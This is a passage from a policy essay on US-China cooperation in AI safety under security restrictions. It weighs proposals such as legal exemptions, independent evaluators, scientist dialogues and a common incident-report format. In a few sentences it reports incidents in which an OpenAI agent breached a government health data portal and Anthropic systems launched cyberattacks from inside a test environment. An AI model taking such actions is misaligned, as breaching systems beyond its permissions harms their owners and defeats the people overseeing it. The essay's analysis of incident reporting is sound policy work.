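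MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from government agencies to meet regularly on a short list of problems, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and unreliable output that could damage critical infrastructure. They would keep chip controls, China's open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They also reject bargaining, because a country that adopts a safety measure only in exchange for something has a reason to drop it later. The governments have so far ignored part of this advice by holding September's session within their trade consultations.

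However, nobody can work out Sheehan's percentages in advance, and a harmless subject may turn out to be valuable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. Researchers pursue it largely to find evidence that AI systems are safe, but a few of their discoveries have inspired designs that need less hardware to run and are no safer. Chinese companies under export controls would benefit more from these designs than American companies would.

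The list of safe subjects would also go out of date. Bucknall and colleagues note that precautions that seem sufficient while nobody considers a technology sensitive may later prove too weak, as with nuclear research before governments securitized it. Somebody would have to revise the list regularly, and each revision would give officials a chance to shorten it.

### An exemption in law

A legal exemption for AI safety research is the least developed of these ideas, although the complaint behind it is common. *AI Export Controls*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, objects that proposed bills would not separate advanced systems that might threaten national security from ordinary commercial uses. An exemption would similarly separate safety research from other AI research.

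The obvious model is the rule for telecoms standards, which exempts an activity rather than approving individuals. A similar rule for AI could let researchers exchange unpublished test code, draft results and descriptions of faults if they intended to publish the outcome, but exclude model weights, hazardous biological details and methods for drawing out dangerous abilities. A junior professor could tell from the rule what she was allowed to share, which she currently can't do without a lawyer. Universities would probably support it, and so would companies that want to share safety findings without asking permission each time.

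An exemption for safety research is hard to define. In 2021 a developer could truthfully have called RLHF safety research, so a broad exemption would have covered one of the most commercially valuable methods in the field. A narrow one would leave out much of the testing that security rules now hinder most. Requiring publication solves part of the problem, because a rival gains no lasting advantage from something everyone will soon be able to read, though it might still gain a year's lead.

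The Commerce Department could easily withdraw an exemption it wrote, and after the June letter to Anthropic nobody could be sure of much notice. An act of Congress would be more durable. Neither would help a researcher in Beijing worried about China's counter-espionage law, so the exemption would need a Chinese counterpart to be of much use.

### Civilian agencies and independent evaluators

Leicht expects securitization to continue, so his remedies aim to spread the power it creates rather than leave it all to intelligence agencies.

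He wants civilian agencies to keep a role in testing AI because Congress and the public can still see some of what they do. He finds CAISI encouraging, since it had looked nearly defunct and then became useful again. He also wants independent evaluators to become better at testing than the NSA. Intelligence agencies could then no longer claim that only they have the expertise, and some officials would be relieved to have fewer strange new risks to handle.

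Leicht likes the National Transportation Safety Board as a model for investigating incidents, because it investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence but does not regulate airlines. He would give similar powers to outside organizations if he could. He also favours protection for whistleblowers, and wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, preferably the FRONTIER Act proposed by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. He would rather Congress act before a crisis, even though a slower bill might be better written, because it tends to hand power to the executive when it legislates in a panic, as it did with the PATRIOT Act in 2001.

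He hopes to win over two groups that usually disagree. People who worry about safety fear that security officials will overlook dangers for political reasons, and people who want faster development fear that the same officials will delay it.

Independent evaluators depend on others for access to the models, as Britain's institute discovered in September. Leicht admits that his measures would not withstand a government determined to override them. His concern is also almost entirely domestic. An American evaluator independent of the NSA remains bound by American export law, and a Chinese laboratory may doubt its independence. His measures could still help cooperation indirectly by sustaining organizations that have a reason to publish their findings and no duty to gather intelligence.

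### Meetings of scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China, the United States and other countries without requiring their governments to agree on anything. The conveners include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, a prominent figure in CnAISDA. The scientists met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024 and in Venice that September, and issued a statement each time. In Beijing they proposed red lines, including one against AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. In Venice they asked states to prepare together for AI emergencies.

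The statements are urgent in tone but ask for no emergency powers, which is roughly what it takes to hold the attention of two rival governments without alarming either. The unofficial setting also helps, because scientists can suggest ideas that officials could not, and both governments can deny involvement if an idea is badly received. Sheehan would use unofficial dialogues for the less sensitive subjects and leave the rest to governments.

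The dialogues cannot bind anyone. Participants who agree that AI should not copy itself may still be far from agreeing on how to test whether it can, and the scientists who know most about such tests may work for companies that won't let them discuss the subject. Enthusiasm for the meetings also calls for some caution, because two of the researchers who rated the safety topics with Bucknall work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues. The meetings also depend partly on being unofficial. If they began to shape policy, security officials in both capitals would look more closely at who attends.

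### Objections to leaving

The objection to nearly all of these proposals is that officials must agree a subject is harmless before it can leave the security domain, and those with the authority to decide this are mostly security officials. The Commerce Department, for example, would almost certainly ask the intelligence agencies what to exclude from an exemption before writing it.

Even so, under a standing rule, officials would decide once, in writing, which activities are safe. At present they can decide each case separately and never explain themselves. Legislators and courts could also examine a published rule. This would make a large difference to someone waiting for permission to send an email, but it falls short of what Wæver wanted because security officials would still decide which activities the rule covers.

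Another worry is that AI safety might lose funding if it became an ordinary technical subject. Security concerns attract attention and budgets, and fear of cyberattacks is what drew Bessent into AI policy.

But fear does not reliably raise money for safety. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. Aviation safety shows that ordinary law can pay for careful testing year after year, although aviation regulators had the advantage of crashes that everyone could see. The loss of urgency would matter little to an inexpensive measure such as a reporting format, but it could be serious for alignment research, which is expensive.

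A rival may also suspect that safety talks are a trick. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a suspicion that China wants talks in order to extract concessions and close the gap in AI. Chinese officials have grounds for suspicion as well. Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, thinks the talks will work only if both sides bring real expertise, including intelligence expertise. Even Sheehan's defence of dialogue has an element of espionage, since he argues that Americans can tell from a long conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, and can use this to predict what they might do.

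Sheehan replies that the talks do not depend on trust. Each side has to become confident that the other understands the risks, which is easier than becoming confident of its intentions. If Chinese officials wanted only to trade safety promises for chips, he would walk away. Participants in joint research can protect themselves more simply by working only on material they will publish, so that a spy at the meeting would learn little that wouldn't be public a few months later.

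### What the incidents of 2026 did

One serious incident could reverse any of these changes, and several incidents in 2026 offered a chance to see how governments react. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia reported after the July attack on Hugging Face that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Leicht adds that Anthropic's systems launched cyberattacks from inside the test environments of Britain's AI Security Institute.

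He thinks each shock, and each reaction to it, tightens official control slightly. Some of the evidence fits this view. In August the White House refused to publish its framework for frontier models, and in September it asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute. But the executive order and the directive to Anthropic came in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot explain them.

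Other reactions moved safety work away from the security domain. METR and Redwood Research, both independent research organizations, examined what had gone wrong at OpenAI, a job that an intelligence agency might easily have claimed. In September the United States and China agreed to set up their incident channel, and in October the NSA helped publish advice on containing agents. Officials seem to have become more protective of the models but also more willing to share knowledge about accidents.

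The incidents probably don't explain all of this, since each decision had other causes. A case like the imagined attack on the Wuhan hospital would be a harder test, because afterward one government might want every detail while the other might be under pressure to reveal none.

### The case for a better security policy

Some people think that taking AI safety out of the security domain is the wrong aim, because AI does endanger states. Leicht objects to using "securitisation" only as a pejorative when the technology has genuine security risks. Developers can usually offer only probabilities, for example that users probably won't find many ways around a safeguard, and he understands why an intelligence official would not accept that. On this view, governments need a security policy that does less damage.

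Abiri's argument that dropping safeguards makes a country less secure supports this view, because it implies that a competent security policy would include regulation. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, wants to combine a narrow safety dialogue with tighter export controls. He thinks a larger American lead would give the United States room to write the AI rules it considers best and then push China to adopt them. He also says tighter controls need not prevent cooperation on safety. The Shenzhen summit gives this claim some support, since it went ahead three days after new chip restrictions.

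In a policy memo reported by Domino Theory, Anthropic made the related argument that if Chinese models caught up, developers in both countries would feel more pressure to release products before testing them properly. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

A security policy better suited to joint safety work would have to be more predictable than the present one. The government could publish its criteria, put expiry dates on restrictions and give researchers a way to appeal. It could also base restrictions on dangerous capabilities instead of users' nationality. Researchers in London or Beijing might hardly notice the difference between this and desecuritization unless they wanted to question the threat itself, because officials could still end that discussion by citing evidence they were not allowed to share.

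The case for keeping a security policy is convincing for the pathogen test but much weaker for a form for reporting when an accident began and how someone stopped it.

### A common incident report, from proposal to collapse

NIST and a Chinese standards institute could propose a common format for the full written account that a company produces days or weeks after an AI incident. Urgent warnings would go through the official channel between the two governments, which was still under development in mid-November according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

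The two teams would begin by agreeing on what to ask. A useful report might cover:

- when the incident began, and when somebody noticed it;
- what kind of system was involved, and what its operators had told it to do;
- what it did instead, and which safeguards were active;
- who or what it harmed, and how the operators stopped it;
- how confident the company is in each answer.

The report would leave out model weights, training methods, unfixed software flaws and the exact instructions that caused the failure. The teams could develop and test the form without exchanging secrets. They would exchange drafts of the form and instructions for filling it in, then each could complete it separately for the same twenty incidents from public sources, including the attack on Hugging Face. If they disagreed about whether seven of the twenty were incidents at all, they would know which definitions to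 rewrite.

They would probably disagree. According to Sheehan, China's early AI rules were mostly about controlling information online, so the Chinese team might want to count a chatbot that spread banned political content. The American team could not accept that. No experiment would settle the disagreement, which is the kind of difficulty Mitrany's critics had in mind. The teams could avoid the problem by agreeing on a common core of categories and letting each country add its own.

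The approvals would be harder to obtain than the technical agreement:

| Decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to take part | Commerce Department, probably after consulting the Treasury and the NSA | The ministry above the institute, probably with the internet regulator |
| Whether to share drafts | Export control lawyers, who would check the exemption for standards work | Officials who check documents for state secrets |
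| Whether people can meet | Visa officers, if the meeting is in the United States | Employers and officials who approve foreign travel |
| Whether companies use the format | Mostly the companies, unless a law requires it | Regulators, who could make it compulsory |

A sentence of support from Trump and Xi would help with the first row but do little for the others. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders who endorse a project get only "a channel rather than a process" unless they have agencies that can define thresholds, reconcile economic and security interests, and authorize the next step. Frequent turnover among senior American officials makes this harder. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the disappointing 2024 Geneva meeting partly on a mismatch between delegations. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign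 policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards trade. For this project, each side would need engineers who can discuss the form and one official senior enough to approve it. Meeting in Singapore could avoid some of the visa trouble.

Two things could bring the project back under security control. If an incident involved a model that the NSA had designated as a covered frontier model, officials might classify what they learned about it. The company would then have to leave much of the form blank, and Chinese readers would guess at what was withheld. The Commerce Department might also use a Chinese company's honest report as evidence for restricting that company, and Chinese companies would then stop filing honest reports.

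Adding a confidential annex to the reports could do as much harm. Hospitals would want to know exactly which flaw an agent had exploited, and an annex would make the reports more useful by including details too sensitive to publish. But the standards exemption covers only work that the participants intend to publish, so every annex might need a licence, and intelligence officers would have a good reason to attend the meetings. The teams would probably do better to refuse the annex and leave urgent technical warnings to the official channel.

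A member of Congress who discovered the project by accident could easily make it sound sinister, so NIST would be wise to explain it at a public hearing before the first meeting. The hearing would invite opposition early, while there was little to lose.

The project might still collapse, perhaps because the trade truce ended or an agent did something terrible. By then the draft format would be public and hard for either government to withdraw. Companies and insurers in both countries could keep using it, and an engineer in Washington could still understand from a Chinese report what had gone wrong.
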